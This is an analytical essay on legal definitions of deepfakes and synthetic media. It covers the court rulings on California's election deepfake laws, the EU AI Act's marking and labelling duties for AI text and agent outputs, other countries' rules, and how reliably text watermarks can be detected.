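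AB 2839 applied only to people who distributed content with malice, meaning that they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but this requirement did not make the law constitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect even a knowing lie. So an intent to deceive voters was not enough to remove that protection without an injury.

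The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supported the state, offered a closer comparison, likening AB 2839 to bans on impersonating government officials and on using someone's likeness without permission. Those bans restrict false appearances whether or not a political claim is true, but EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

### Words the court found too vague

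A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it prohibits, and courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech. The judge faulted the law's phrases about harm to a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects" and about undermining confidence in an outcome because he thought both depended on value judgements.

His example was a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her supporters and offend other voters, so whether it harms her prospects depends on who sees it. Suppose it raises her support by 2 points among voters who favour open borders and lowers it by 3 points among the rest. She then loses half a point overall in a district where half the voters favour open borders, and gains half a point in one where 70 percent do. The person who posts the video can't know in advance which voters it will reach.

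Vagueness is a stronger objection to "electoral prospects" than to "reputation", a word that defamation courts have applied for centuries. A law limited to reputation would have been less vague, but it would still have punished only unflattering fakes.

### Why the parody disclaimer failed

AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if they carried a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". *Humor Wins* (2025), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom, quotes the requirement that the notice's text be at least as large as the largest other text in the work. The judge found that the notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos.

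California compared the notice to campaign funding disclosures, which courts review more leniently. The judge replied that satire is creative work and that a compulsory notice "would kill the joke". California then suggested keeping the notice and dropping the size rule. The judge refused because the rest of the law had already failed, and what remained would have required labels from humorists but not from people who meant to deceive.

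The EU has a similar but softer rule. Article 50 of the AI Act still requires disclosure when a deep fake is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A line in the closing credits might be enough, though it would do little for someone who sees only a ten-second clip without the credits. People can also disagree about what is "evidently" satirical, as the governor and Kohls did over the Harris video.

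The order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. The law formally remains in place for everyone else, though the state would face the same arguments in any new case.

### AB 2655 and the appeal

The companion law, AB 2655, used almost the same definition but failed in court for a different reason. It required large platforms to let users report deceptive election content, to respond within 36 hours, and to remove or label whatever met the definition. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that the same judge ruled against it on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The judge reasoned that publishers remove and label posts, so a state cannot penalize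 a platform for failing to do so.

The judge did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, although *Humor Wins* describes both laws as ruled unconstitutional. A perfect definition would not have changed the ruling on AB 2655.

The definition still shaped the platforms' complaint. A moderator would have had to know whether the person shown was a candidate, when the election was and whether the candidate had really said the words. The law covered at least 866 candidates in California in 2026, and it did not define "elected official". Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) quotes the legislature's committees, which had warned that platforms would need "arcane" information and would err towards blocking. A platform risked a lawsuit if it left a reported video online, but the law imposed no penalty for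 removing genuine videos.

News organizations could escape AB 2655's duties only by labelling deceptive content, so they first had to work out what a "reasonable person" would take for authentic. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) calls this difficult because audiences vary so much in age and media literacy. It adds that the law's exemption for satire offered weak protection because the legislature had not defined satire.

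California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. The appeal, No. 25-6138, concerns only AB 2655. In January 2026 the state asked the court to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

California argues, in a brief quoted by X Corp., that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion and requires them to act on any content that meets the definition, whatever they think of it. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids forcing a platform to make a publishing decision, and that deciding what meets the definition takes plenty of judgement anyway. X Corp. has the stronger argument, because under the state's theory a law could escape Section 230 simply by being stricter.

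The plaintiffs answered in March 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with the judge about Section 230, it does not need to consider the definition. If it sets the ruling aside, the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service ends, and the First Amendment claims the judge left open are revived. Alliance Defending Freedom also asks the appeals court to rule on those claims now, citing a January 2026 decision by a federal court in Hawaii, *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

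### The Minnesota cases

Ten days after his California suit, Kohls sued over Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The law punishes people who share a deepfake near an election without the depicted person's consent, if it was made to injure a candidate or influence the result.

In January 2025 a federal judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend Minnesota's law. Franson had waited more than a year after the legislature passed it, which suggested that she faced no urgent harm. Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. Its definition covers only media that a reasonable person would believe, and a reasonable person would not believe his videos because he labels them as parody. The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision later that year.

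These rulings show how much depends on how a court reads "reasonable person". Kohls's label put his work outside the Minnesota definition, while the California judge thought videos like his could fall within AB 2839 because ordinary people had mistaken them for real. The Minnesota ruling helps parodists as long as the label stays attached. Someone who reposted the Harris video without its title might be breaking the law, though they could answer that Kohls had not made it to injure anyone. The rulings do not settle whether the Minnesota definition is constitutional, and X Corp. brought a separate challenge to the law in April 2025.

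### The dilemma

The Californian and Minnesotan cases point to a problem that better wording cannot fully remove:

1. A law against deceptive media should not punish media that deceives and harms nobody.
2. A definition that considers only how someone made a file cannot separate the deceptive from the harmless.
3. Adding falsity, harm or intent can separate them, but only if somebody decides what happened, how viewers will react or what the maker meant.
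4. During a campaign, whoever decides has power over political speech, has little time, and may be wrong or partisan.

So the law either covers harmless media or gives someone that power.

Adding exceptions for films, filters and minor edits to the simple definition does not refute the second premise. The useful exceptions, such as those for minor edits in the EU, India and California, all refer to meaning, so applying them requires a judgment about deception.

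The fourth premise is too strong. Courts judge truth every day in trials for fraud, perjury and defamation, and few people regard this as censorship. Those trials are acceptable because the accuser has to prove a specific falsehood and usually an injury, with time for evidence. AB 2839 did not require proof of injury, and AB 2655 replaced the trial with a 36-hour deadline. Letting a court decide after a proper case is much less worrying than letting a moderator decide, but the ruling may come months after the vote.

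The dilemma also depends on the penalty. It is severe for bans and damages, milder for visible labels and slight for hidden marks.

### Narrower rules

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by banning impersonation instead of deception in general, as EPIC's comparison suggests. The law would apply when someone passes off a cloned voice or face as a message from the person it imitates. In the case of the New Hampshire calls, which it would cover, a court would decide whether Biden had made or authorized the call. He can answer that, and no one would have to estimate the call's effect on the vote. The rule would also be neutral, since it would cover a fake endorsement that helps a candidate as well as a fake confession that hurts one.

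An impersonation rule would need wording such as "pass off" to exclude parody, which is also imitation. That wording would make intent part of the definition again, though in a form that is easier to prove. A caller who uses Biden's voice and displays a false number has left better evidence of his purpose than someone who posts a video under a joke title. The rule would also miss fakes that show no one speaking, such as a generated fire at a polling station.

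A faked fire at a polling station would fall under a rule against false information about voting if it led people to think the station had closed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested limiting the law to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. An official can check such a statement against a published notice without taking a political side, and the answer does not depend on the audience.

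This rule might not cover the New Hampshire calls, though. Urging people to stay at home is not a false statement about when or where to vote, so a state would need the impersonation rule as well. The voting rule also needn't mention AI, because a printed leaflet with the wrong date keeps people from voting just as effectively. It would therefore protect elections without defining synthetic media.

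The judge also suggested allowing only candidates to sue, and only over false speech that had actually harmed them. Under that limit, strangers could not have used AB 2839 to harass a humorist. But it would do little for voters, who could not sue, and a candidate who lost by 300 votes would struggle to prove that the fake caused the loss.

The last option is to drop falsity, harm and intent and require a neutral statement of origin, such as "voice generated with AI". A court would only have to find out how someone made the recording, and the rule would treat flattering and unflattering fakes alike. This option is still legally risky in the United States. The judge in *Kohls* relied on earlier decisions that apply strict scrutiny even to purely factual notices when they compel noncommercial speech, and on one that rejected a health warning for taking up 20 percent of an advertisement. A short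 notice would be more likely to survive than California's, though a humorist could still object to it.

Viewers may also read too much into a neutral notice. The notice would be accurate on both the Harris parody and an advertisement in which a cloned voice reads a candidate's real words. A voter who had learned to treat it as a warning would then disbelieve words the candidate wrote.

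## Which outputs of a general-purpose model count

Even a law that requires only a neutral notice of origin must specify which outputs need one. Legislators wrote most definitions of synthetic media with fake pictures and recordings in mind, but providers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) now have to apply them to systems that also write reports, translate letters, summarize meetings, write software and book hotel rooms. The medium element of a definition determines which of these outputs a provider has to mark, and the laws differ on this, especially for text.

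### What the EU's marking duty covers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act lists audio, image, video and text. The European Commission treats that list as exhaustive and defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and interpret. Virtual reality counts as video, but the geometric data behind a 3-D scene does not have to be marked.

The Commission's guidelines exclude many outputs that would fall under a literal reading of the four media. According to the guidelines, the marking duty exists to help people distinguish AI content from other content, so it doesn't cover material that people never perceive or that nobody expects them to interpret, verify or act on.

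| Output | Mark needed? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's 600-word answer | Yes | It is text that people read |
| An agent's published report | Yes | People can perceive the result of the action |
| A single word, image caption or button label | No | It is too short |
| Source code or a configuration file | No | A computer interprets it |
| Messages that only software reads | No | No person sees them |
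| A model's chain of thought (its working notes before it answers) | No | It is an intermediate step |
| A web request or browser action | No | Nobody is meant to perceive it directly |
| A playlist or ranking of existing items | No | The system creates nothing new |
| Dates copied from contracts into a table for internal analysis | No | The system extracts data without summarizing it |

A small addition can take an output outside some of these exclusions. An agent can copy the expiry dates of 40 contracts into a table without marking it, but if it adds a paragraph explaining that most of the contracts expire before June, that paragraph is a summary and needs a mark.

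A narrow exemption also covers business use. The output must be strictly technical, be seen only by a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organizations, and not be intended to leave the company. An AI-written maintenance procedure for a factory's 30 engineers can qualify, but an AI-written memo to them about parental leave cannot because it isn't technical, even though it is no more likely to deceive them.

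The Commission does not specify how short a "short sequence" is, and its examples are mostly single words and labels. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the EU's voluntary code of practice requires marks on generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A 90-word apology from an airline is much longer than a button label, so the guidelines seem to require a mark on it, but a provider that has signed the code can leave it unmarked. The signatory is fairly safe in doing so, because regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. A provider that has not signed would have to justify the omission itself.

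### Comments, web pages and pictures drawn by code

Source code is readable text under the Commission's definition, but it is outside the duty because its purpose is to run on a computer. The exclusion can extend to comments that form "an integral part" of the code. If a coding agent writes a program with 300 words of comments and a separate 300-word user guide, only the guide needs a mark, even if the wording is identical.

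Programmers often run software that collects code comments and publishes them as a documentation website. The marking duty doesn't cover that software either, because it only rearranges existing content, so the 300 words reach the same readers unmarked. This does little harm, since few people care who wrote the documentation for a date-formatting function, but it means a provider could not defend the distinction by saying that nobody reads comments.

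The exclusion also lists markup languages, where it is harder to apply. Web pages are written in HTML, a markup language, so under a literal reading an AI-written news article delivered as a web page is source code. The Commission can't have intended that, because a provider could then avoid the duty by changing the file format. It makes more sense to treat the formatting instructions as code and the sentences a visitor sees as text. The same should apply to a program whose only function is to print an essay.

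Models can also produce images by writing text. An SVG file contains written instructions for drawing an image, such as the position and colour of each shape, so it is both code and a picture. At least one provider treats it as a picture. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, attaches signed provenance metadata to SVG files as well as to ordinary image formats.

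A picture drawn by an AI-written program has a better case for escaping the duty, because ordinary software does the drawing. The Commission excludes content that results from simple data processing and gives a rendered frame as an example. That exclusion is reasonable for a bar chart of a company's sales, but less so for a convincing weather map with an invented hurricane on it. A test based on what the file shows would require the map to be marked, however the model produced it.

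### Messages that a person may never read

Agents make the medium element harder to apply because much of their output goes to other software. The European Commission excludes messages intended exclusively for machines and processed automatically, as long as no person perceives them. An agent usually cannot detect whether a person perceives its messages.

Suppose an agent emails a hotel to book a room. At some hotels, software reads the message and enters the booking, while at others a clerk does. The message might need a mark only if a clerk reads it. The word "exclusively" is a reason to mark it in both cases, since the provider cannot rule out a human reader. A provider could simply presume that prose sent to an outside address has a human reader and that structured data sent to another program does not.

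People may also read machine messages later. If two companies' AI purchasing agents negotiate a price in English and the deal goes wrong, a manager will open the transcript. The messages were intended for machines, but a person has now perceived them, and the guidelines refer to both intention and perception in the same sentence. Whether a message must be marked has to depend on the intention when it was sent, because a provider cannot mark it retroactively.

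When an agent submits a web form, the click is outside the marking duty because it leaves nothing to mark. But the agent may first have typed a 300-word complaint into the form, and somebody will probably read that text. Similarly, the exclusion for chain of thought is easy to defend while the reasoning stays hidden. But many chatbots now show users a summary of it, and a summary written for display is no longer an intermediate step.

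The medium element does not cover actions. An agent that cancels a flight or deletes a folder may affect someone far more than a generated picture would, but it produces no audio, image, video or text to mark. Article 50(1) of the AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A hotel clerk who exchanges messages with an AI booking agent may be entitled to that information, even if every message is too short for a watermark.

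### Text in California, India, China and South Korea

Other legislatures have drawn the list of media differently.

| Law | Text | Images, audio and video | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Yes, except code and very short outputs | Yes | Since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | No | Yes | Since 2 August 2026; amended 30 September |
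| India, 2026 rules | No | Only realistic depictions of individuals or events | Since 20 February 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | Yes | Yes, and virtual scenes | Since 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes, with a stricter rule for realistic content | Since 22 January 2026 |

An amended version of California's bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have required providers to offer a tool for checking whether their systems had created a piece of text. The enacted wording, in ETO's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), refers only to image, video and audio content.

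TechInformed observes that the statute's definition of a generative AI system includes those that write text, although its duties apply only to the other media. A company whose chatbot produces only text is therefore a "covered provider". Read literally, the statute requires the company to offer a free tool for checking whether its system made a picture, even though the system cannot make pictures. Now that SB 1000 has removed the user threshold, this requirement covers even a hobbyist's public chatbot, with a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation. A court would probably not enforce such a pointless duty, but the legislature could have limited the definition to systems that make the covered media.

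SB 1000 also changed the rule for edited pictures. The original law required a hidden disclosure only in media that a provider's system had "created". The amended text, as CalMatters reproduces it, also requires one in media the system altered, except through listed minor modifications. The disclosure must state whether the system created or altered the media. Providers no longer have to offer an optional visible label.

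Excluding text means that the same words have a different legal status when they are spoken. If a Californian asks an assistant for the news and reads the answer on a screen, the state's rule requires no disclosure. If the assistant reads the answer aloud in a synthetic voice, the result is audio content, and the provider must include a hidden disclosure where technically feasible. The difference has some logic, since a voice can impersonate a particular person in a way that plain text cannot, but the California rule applies regardless of whose voice it is.

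India's definition covers a realistic video of a newsreader presenting an invented news report, but not the same report written as an article.

China's labeling rules cover text on the same terms as images. Providers must put a visible notice in or around text whose synthetic origin could confuse the public, and must add an implicit label to file metadata. The metadata label works much better for downloaded documents than for pasted text, because copying text out of a file leaves the metadata behind.

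South Korea's AI Basic Act defines generative AI in words close to California's, as a system that imitates the structure and characteristics of data to produce text, sound, images, video and other outputs. Unlike California's law, its disclosure duty covers all of these outputs. Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-generated. If sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality, a stricter rule requires companies to disclose that they are AI-generated in a way users can clearly recognize. Text falls under the lighter rule even when it is indistinguishable from human writing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

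### Text on matters of public interest

The EU separately requires the deployer, which could be a newspaper, a ministry or a company, to label text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include health, consumer safety and local government. Its examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, AI-edited parts of a lifestyle article on diets and disease, and a weather service's automatic storm warning. The labelling duty does not cover fantasy novels, most product descriptions or advice that a consultant writes for a single client. A chatbot's news summary needs no visible label if only the person who asked for it can see it. If that person pastes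 the summary into a professional newsletter about politics, it counts as published.

A deep fake picture generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label. For text, the date of publication matters, so an unreviewed article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if the publisher posts it on or after 2 August.

Most publishers will want to know how much review the exception requires. Spell-checking isn't enough, nor is an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text in question, nor a second AI system followed by a human skim. The Commission describes two acceptable forms:

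- Human review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text, with fact-checking as a minimum.
- Editorial control means that an editor has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its facts and sources.

A general newspaper can meet the standard of editorial control somewhat more easily than that of knowledgeable review. An editor with no medical training could hardly review the diet article knowledgeably, but could check its claims against published studies and refuse to run it.

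Neither form requires a set number of minutes or a set share of facts checked, so the workload is the best practical indication of whether the exception applies. Suppose a website publishes 60 AI-written articles a day and has one editor, who works eight hours. The editor has eight minutes for each article. If an article contains 12 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check, a proper review takes 36 minutes, and the editor can review about 13 articles a day. To plausibly claim the exception for all 60, the site would have to hire four more editors or check only a fifth of the claims. Checking a sample of articles wouldn't help, because the exception depends on how each text was handled.

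The law may not require reviewers to check every claim. A sensible standard would require them to identify the facts that would matter most if wrong and show how they checked them. A publisher could meet this standard with brief notes, which a regulator could also inspect.

Critics dislike that the exception lets a publisher release a fully AI-written article without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread carries a hidden mark (Stan, 2026, *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*). The difference makes some sense because the two duties have different purposes. The hidden mark records that software produced the words. The visible label warns readers that nobody has taken responsibility for the text, which is why an editor's review can replace it. But readers see no notice of the review either, so they have to trust the publisher's account of its own procedures, and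 publishers have a financial incentive to overstate them.

### One agent session under four sets of rules

Suppose a ferry company is about to open the only winter route to an island. A member of staff gives an AI agent one long instruction, and the agent produces five things:

- an English translation of the company's press release, which a person wrote in Danish
- a 250-word summary of the release for the company's website
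- a short program that uploads both texts
- a retouched photograph of the ferry, brighter than the original and without a litter bin that stood on the quay
- an 80-word email to a hotel, booking rooms for visiting journalists

The table shows what each output requires, assuming that the provider offers the agent in all four places.

| Output | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
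| Translated press release | No hidden mark; perhaps a visible label | Nothing | Probably a label | Nothing |
| Summary | Hidden mark; visible label unless somebody reviews it | Nothing | Label | Nothing |
| Upload program | Nothing | Nothing | Unclear | Nothing |
| Retouched photograph | Probably nothing | Hidden disclosure | Probably a label | Probably nothing |
| Booking email | Hidden mark, unless only software reads it | Nothing | Probably a label | Nothing |

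No output requires a mark or label under all four sets of rules.

The translation's entry in the EU column is odd because the text may need a visible label but not a hidden mark. The European Commission exempts translations from the hidden mark, but it lists a translated article that a person has reviewed among the texts that don't need the visible label, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need one. If nobody checks the English release, the ferry company may have to label a text that the agent's provider did not have to mark. The rule is defensible because a mistranslated timetable could strand people, but a company that reads only the marking rules would miss it.

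The summary is about the only winter ferry to an island, which is probably a matter of public interest because public services are on the Commission's list. An employee who knows the route could compare the 250 words with the original release in ten minutes and take responsibility for the result. The summary would then not need the label, but it would keep the hidden mark.

California is strict only about the photograph. Its closed list of minor modifications includes operations such as cropping, sharpening and changing colour. Brightening is on the list but erasing a litter bin isn't, so the provider must include a disclosure. The EU would look at whether the removal changed the picture's meaning, which it hardly does. India's rules probably don't cover the photograph either, because it shows no individual and arguably no event, and the edit looks like routine good-faith editing.

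The email is about 107 tokens long, below the 200-token minimum in the EU's code, so a provider that has signed the code needn't watermark it even if a clerk reads it. If the agent then answers the clerk's questions, the duty to disclose an AI interaction matters more than any mark in the text.

The Chinese column is the least certain because the labelling measures refer to text in general, with no list like the Commission's that separates code, translations or short messages from other writing. The measures also regulate services offered to the public, so an agent that a company runs only for its own staff might fall outside them.

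In practice, the agent's provider may not sort the outputs. Anthropic watermarks all text that supported models generate, whether through its chat product, its coding agent or its developer interface. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a communications team could therefore put an AI watermark on a press release that people drafted and Claude only translated or tidied. The ferry company's English release would be such a case.

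Marking everything is easiest for the provider because the mark is added as the model chooses its words. To leave exempt text unmarked, the provider would have to decide before the first word whether a request is a translation, a polish or a rewrite, and one answer may contain all three. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Waters, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply to critics that the mark shows that Claude processed the text, not necessarily that Claude wrote it. This is accurate, but a teacher or employer who sees a positive result may miss the distinction. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) objects that a rule aimed at deepfakes now stigmatizes ordinary writing.

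### How reliably software can mark text

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one, usually with some randomness. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence those picks. In a simple version, the key divides the possible tokens at each step into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of an unmarked text and more than half of a marked one.

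The method works only if the text is long enough for the surplus to stand out and the model has a choice of words. There is only one good way to finish "the capital of France is", and the choice is also narrow in computer code, quotations and legal formulas. Anthropic lists a related limit for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose output may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens.

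In October 2026, OpenAI published figures for its own text watermark. With a target false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent, the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages, and 17 percent after a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

The simple green-and-red scheme shows why detection can fall so steeply. (OpenAI's method may work differently.) Of 200 tokens written without the watermark, 100 will be green on average. To keep false alarms to 1 percent, the detector should flag a passage only if it has at least 117. If the watermark raises the green share to 61 percent, a marked passage has 122 on average, and the detector catches about 79 percent of them. The same calculation for other lengths gives these results:

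| Length of unedited passage | Share the detector catches |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 22% |
| 100 tokens | 45% |
| 200 tokens | 79% |
| 400 tokens | 98% |
| 800 tokens | Over 99.9% |

Suppose somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random. If that affected only the replaced words, the green share would fall to about 58 percent and the detector would still catch half of the passages. But many schemes make the green half depend on the preceding tokens, so that nobody can learn a fixed list of green words. Replacing a token can then also change the colours of the tokens after it. If each colour depends on the two preceding tokens, a token is sure to keep its colour only when all three are unchanged, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent, of the time. The green share falls to less than 55 percent, and the detector catches about 15 percent of the passages, close to OpenAI's figure.

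Edited text is easier to detect when it is longer. Under the same assumptions, the detector would catch 62 percent of 800-token passages after the same amount of editing. Text marks are therefore fairly good evidence about long documents copied with little change, but poor evidence about short or heavily revised ones. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses with short, translated and heavily edited text.

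The calculation also suggests that a 200-token minimum makes more sense for detection than for marking. A 100-token answer is too short to check on its own, but a student could request an essay in five such answers and paste them together. If the provider had marked each answer, the detector would catch more than 99 percent of these 500-token essays. A provider that skipped answers under 200 tokens would leave the whole essay unmarked.

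Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a reader has to check a text with several companies' detectors. If ten providers each offered a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written texts, and their errors were independent, checking with all ten would produce at least one false alarm for 9.6 percent of human-written texts.

ArentFox Schiff raises a different objection, that watermarking sometimes makes a model choose a less precise word because the scheme favours it. This is a fair criticism of schemes that bias the model towards a "green" list of words. Other schemes use the watermark key only to replace the random draw the model would make anyway, so over many texts each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't change the meaning, quality or readability of a response.

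### What a "technically feasible" duty requires

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission considers a solution feasible if a provider can implement it with technology available now. Providers don't have to use experimental methods, but they must keep up as the state of the art improves. Feasibility is an objective standard, so a small company can't call a method infeasible merely because its own engineers can't build it, although costs can affect how much it must do.

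Providers can no longer argue that marking long passages of ordinary prose is infeasible. Anthropic marks text worldwide, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. A large provider that did not mark its text would have to explain why its models were different.

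Robustness is much harder to demand. The Commission defines it as surviving both common alterations and deliberate attacks, and a careful editor can change a quarter of the words in a draft. If OpenAI's 17 percent is near the best that current methods achieve on short passages, the feasibility limit excuses that result. Regulators could reasonably require providers to publish their detection and false-alarm rates for several text lengths and amounts of editing. These figures would let outsiders judge whether a provider had fallen behind and stop users from treating a negative result as proof of human authorship.

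For short or edited text, providers can also use fingerprinting and logging, which the law firm PLMJ lists among the EU code's complementary measures. With logging, a provider keeps a record of its outputs and checks submitted text against it. This would identify the 80-word booking email exactly, which no watermark could do reliably. But it requires the company to store what users generate, including private letters and medical questions, and EU data protection law tends to discourage such storage. Keeping only a compact fingerprint of each passage reduces the privacy risk, but a fingerprint that matches only exact copies fails if anyone changes a word.

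The most immediate shortfall is in detection. The Commission treats marking and detection as parts of the same duty and considers a mark insufficient if no means of detecting it is available. On 2 December, the last day of the transition period for older systems, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

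Providers have reason to be cautious about open detectors. Anyone who can test a text as often as they like can keep rewording it until the mark disappears. If the detector runs on the user's device, as the Commission would ideally like, it may also contain the secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can put the provider's mark on text its model didn't generate. Running the detector on the provider's server and limiting the number of checks avoids most of these problems. SB 1000 already lets providers in California restrict access to their verification tools to prevent misuse, though those tools don't have to check text.

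A start-up that sells a writing assistant under its own name is itself a provider, even if the assistant runs on another company's model. The Commission allows the start-up to rely on the model company's mark but holds it responsible for complying. OpenAI, for example, lets developers who use its models through its programming interface opt in to the text watermark. A start-up that never turns the watermark on has failed to use an available solution, and can hardly claim that marking was technically infeasible.

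## What should trigger a label, and what it should say

A watermark can show that a model produced a file, but a legislature still has to decide when people should see a notice and what it should say. The two decisions depend on each other. "Made with AI" on a retouched wedding photograph is accurate as a report of the tools used, but misleading if viewers take it as a warning.

### Three triggers

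A law can require a label whenever someone used AI, only when AI substantially altered the content, or only when the content is likely to deceive people.

One argument for labelling any use of AI is that makers usually know whether they used it, so they can comply without predicting how anyone will react. The argument also assumes that people want to know about AI even when nothing false is involved, and that a neutral notice does little harm to honest makers. China's labelling measures come closest to requiring a label for any use of AI. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), a response to the first draft of the EU's code of practice, is fairly consistent with this approach. It favours one standard icon, similar to an information symbol, that people can open for details, with no grades of AI involvement.

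Labels fail to distinguish between very different acts. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* compares a photographer who uses generative AI to erase a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who uses it to fabricate a picture of a politician.

A threshold of substantial alteration would separate those two. It assumes that viewers don't care about trivial edits, that labelling them makes people ignore labels, and that somebody can tell a trivial edit from a substantial one. The EU's exceptions to its marking duty follow this reasoning, as does India's exclusion for good-faith editing. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, as the erased padlock showed. Testing instead whether an edit changes the meaning is close to testing whether it deceives. The threshold would also require a label on the generated picture of a sphinx over the Eiffel Tower, which is entirely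 synthetic but deceives nobody.

Companies and their lawyers tend to prefer a test of deception. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* warns against broad labels that don't distinguish harmless synthetic content from false or misleading content. Google, in its response to the second draft of the code, treats "the need for deceptiveness" as part of the meaning of "deep fake". On this view a label exists to prevent false beliefs, and it works better if people see it rarely. But the test requires somebody to predict what an audience will believe, and California's election law failed in *Kohls v. Bonta* partly because it required that judgement.

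Deception is also too narrow a trigger for labels to cover everything people care about. Suppose a widow receives a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote for her late husband's colleague. Every statement in it may be true, and the colleague may mean all of it, but she might still want to know that a chatbot wrote it.

| Case | Any use of AI | Substantial alteration with AI | Likely deception, any tool |
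|---|---|---|---|
| Power line erased from a landscape | Label | Probably no label | No label |
| Padlock erased from a fire exit | Label | Label, if meaning counts | Label |
| Sphinx over the Eiffel Tower | Label | Label | No label |
| Chatbot's condolence letter | Label | Label | Probably no label |
| Two genuine clips joined by hand to fake a confession | No label | No label | Label |

How well a trigger performs depends on what the label is for. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts involve AI and 120 of those are substantial alterations. Fifteen of the 120 are deceptive, as are 20 posts made without AI. A reviewer who looks for deception catches 80 percent of the deceptive posts and wrongly labels 2 percent of the non-deceptive ones.

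| Trigger | Posts labelled | Deceptive posts labelled | Share of labels that are on deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | 300 | 15 of 35 | 5% |
| Substantial alteration with AI | 120 | 15 of 35 | 12.5% |
| Likely deception, AI content only | 18 | 12 of 35 | 67% |
| Likely deception, any tool | 47 | 28 of 35 | 60% |

If every use of AI is labeled, all 300 labels correctly report which tools people used, but they are almost useless as warnings because 19 out of 20 are on honest posts. The reviewer's labels are much better warnings, but when the reviewer covers all 1,000 posts, 19 of the 47 labels are false accusations.

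### The EU's two definitions

The EU uses all three triggers. Providers must mark content based on its origin, with exceptions for minor alterations. Deployers must label content that is likely to deceive, and a separate rule covers text that nobody has reviewed. This division makes sense because only the deployer can tell whether a picture will appear in a novel or a news report.

But the deployer then has to make the hard decision about what would deceive. AI Central complained in March 2026 that the EU had left this decision to the people it meant to regulate, without giving them criteria. The July guidelines have since supplied some. According to Faegre Drinker, content may fall outside the definition of a deep fake where the audience doesn't expect authenticity. But the Commission's examples of deep fakes include digital replicas of real people, advertisements that make products look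 different from reality, and actors made to look younger with AI. A film studio therefore has to disclose the younger face but not the generated prairie behind it. Audiences know that films are fiction, so the distinction probably rests on the idea that they still expect to see the actor's real face.

The wording of the label creates another problem, because it doesn't match the trigger. The EU's visible label is the acronym "AI", which indicates that AI was used, but deployers must put it only on content that would otherwise deceive and on unreviewed text. The final code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, states that the label isn't meant to inform people about trustworthiness. Viewers may still take it as a sign that a picture is untrustworthy if nearly every picture they see labelled "AI" would otherwise have fooled them.

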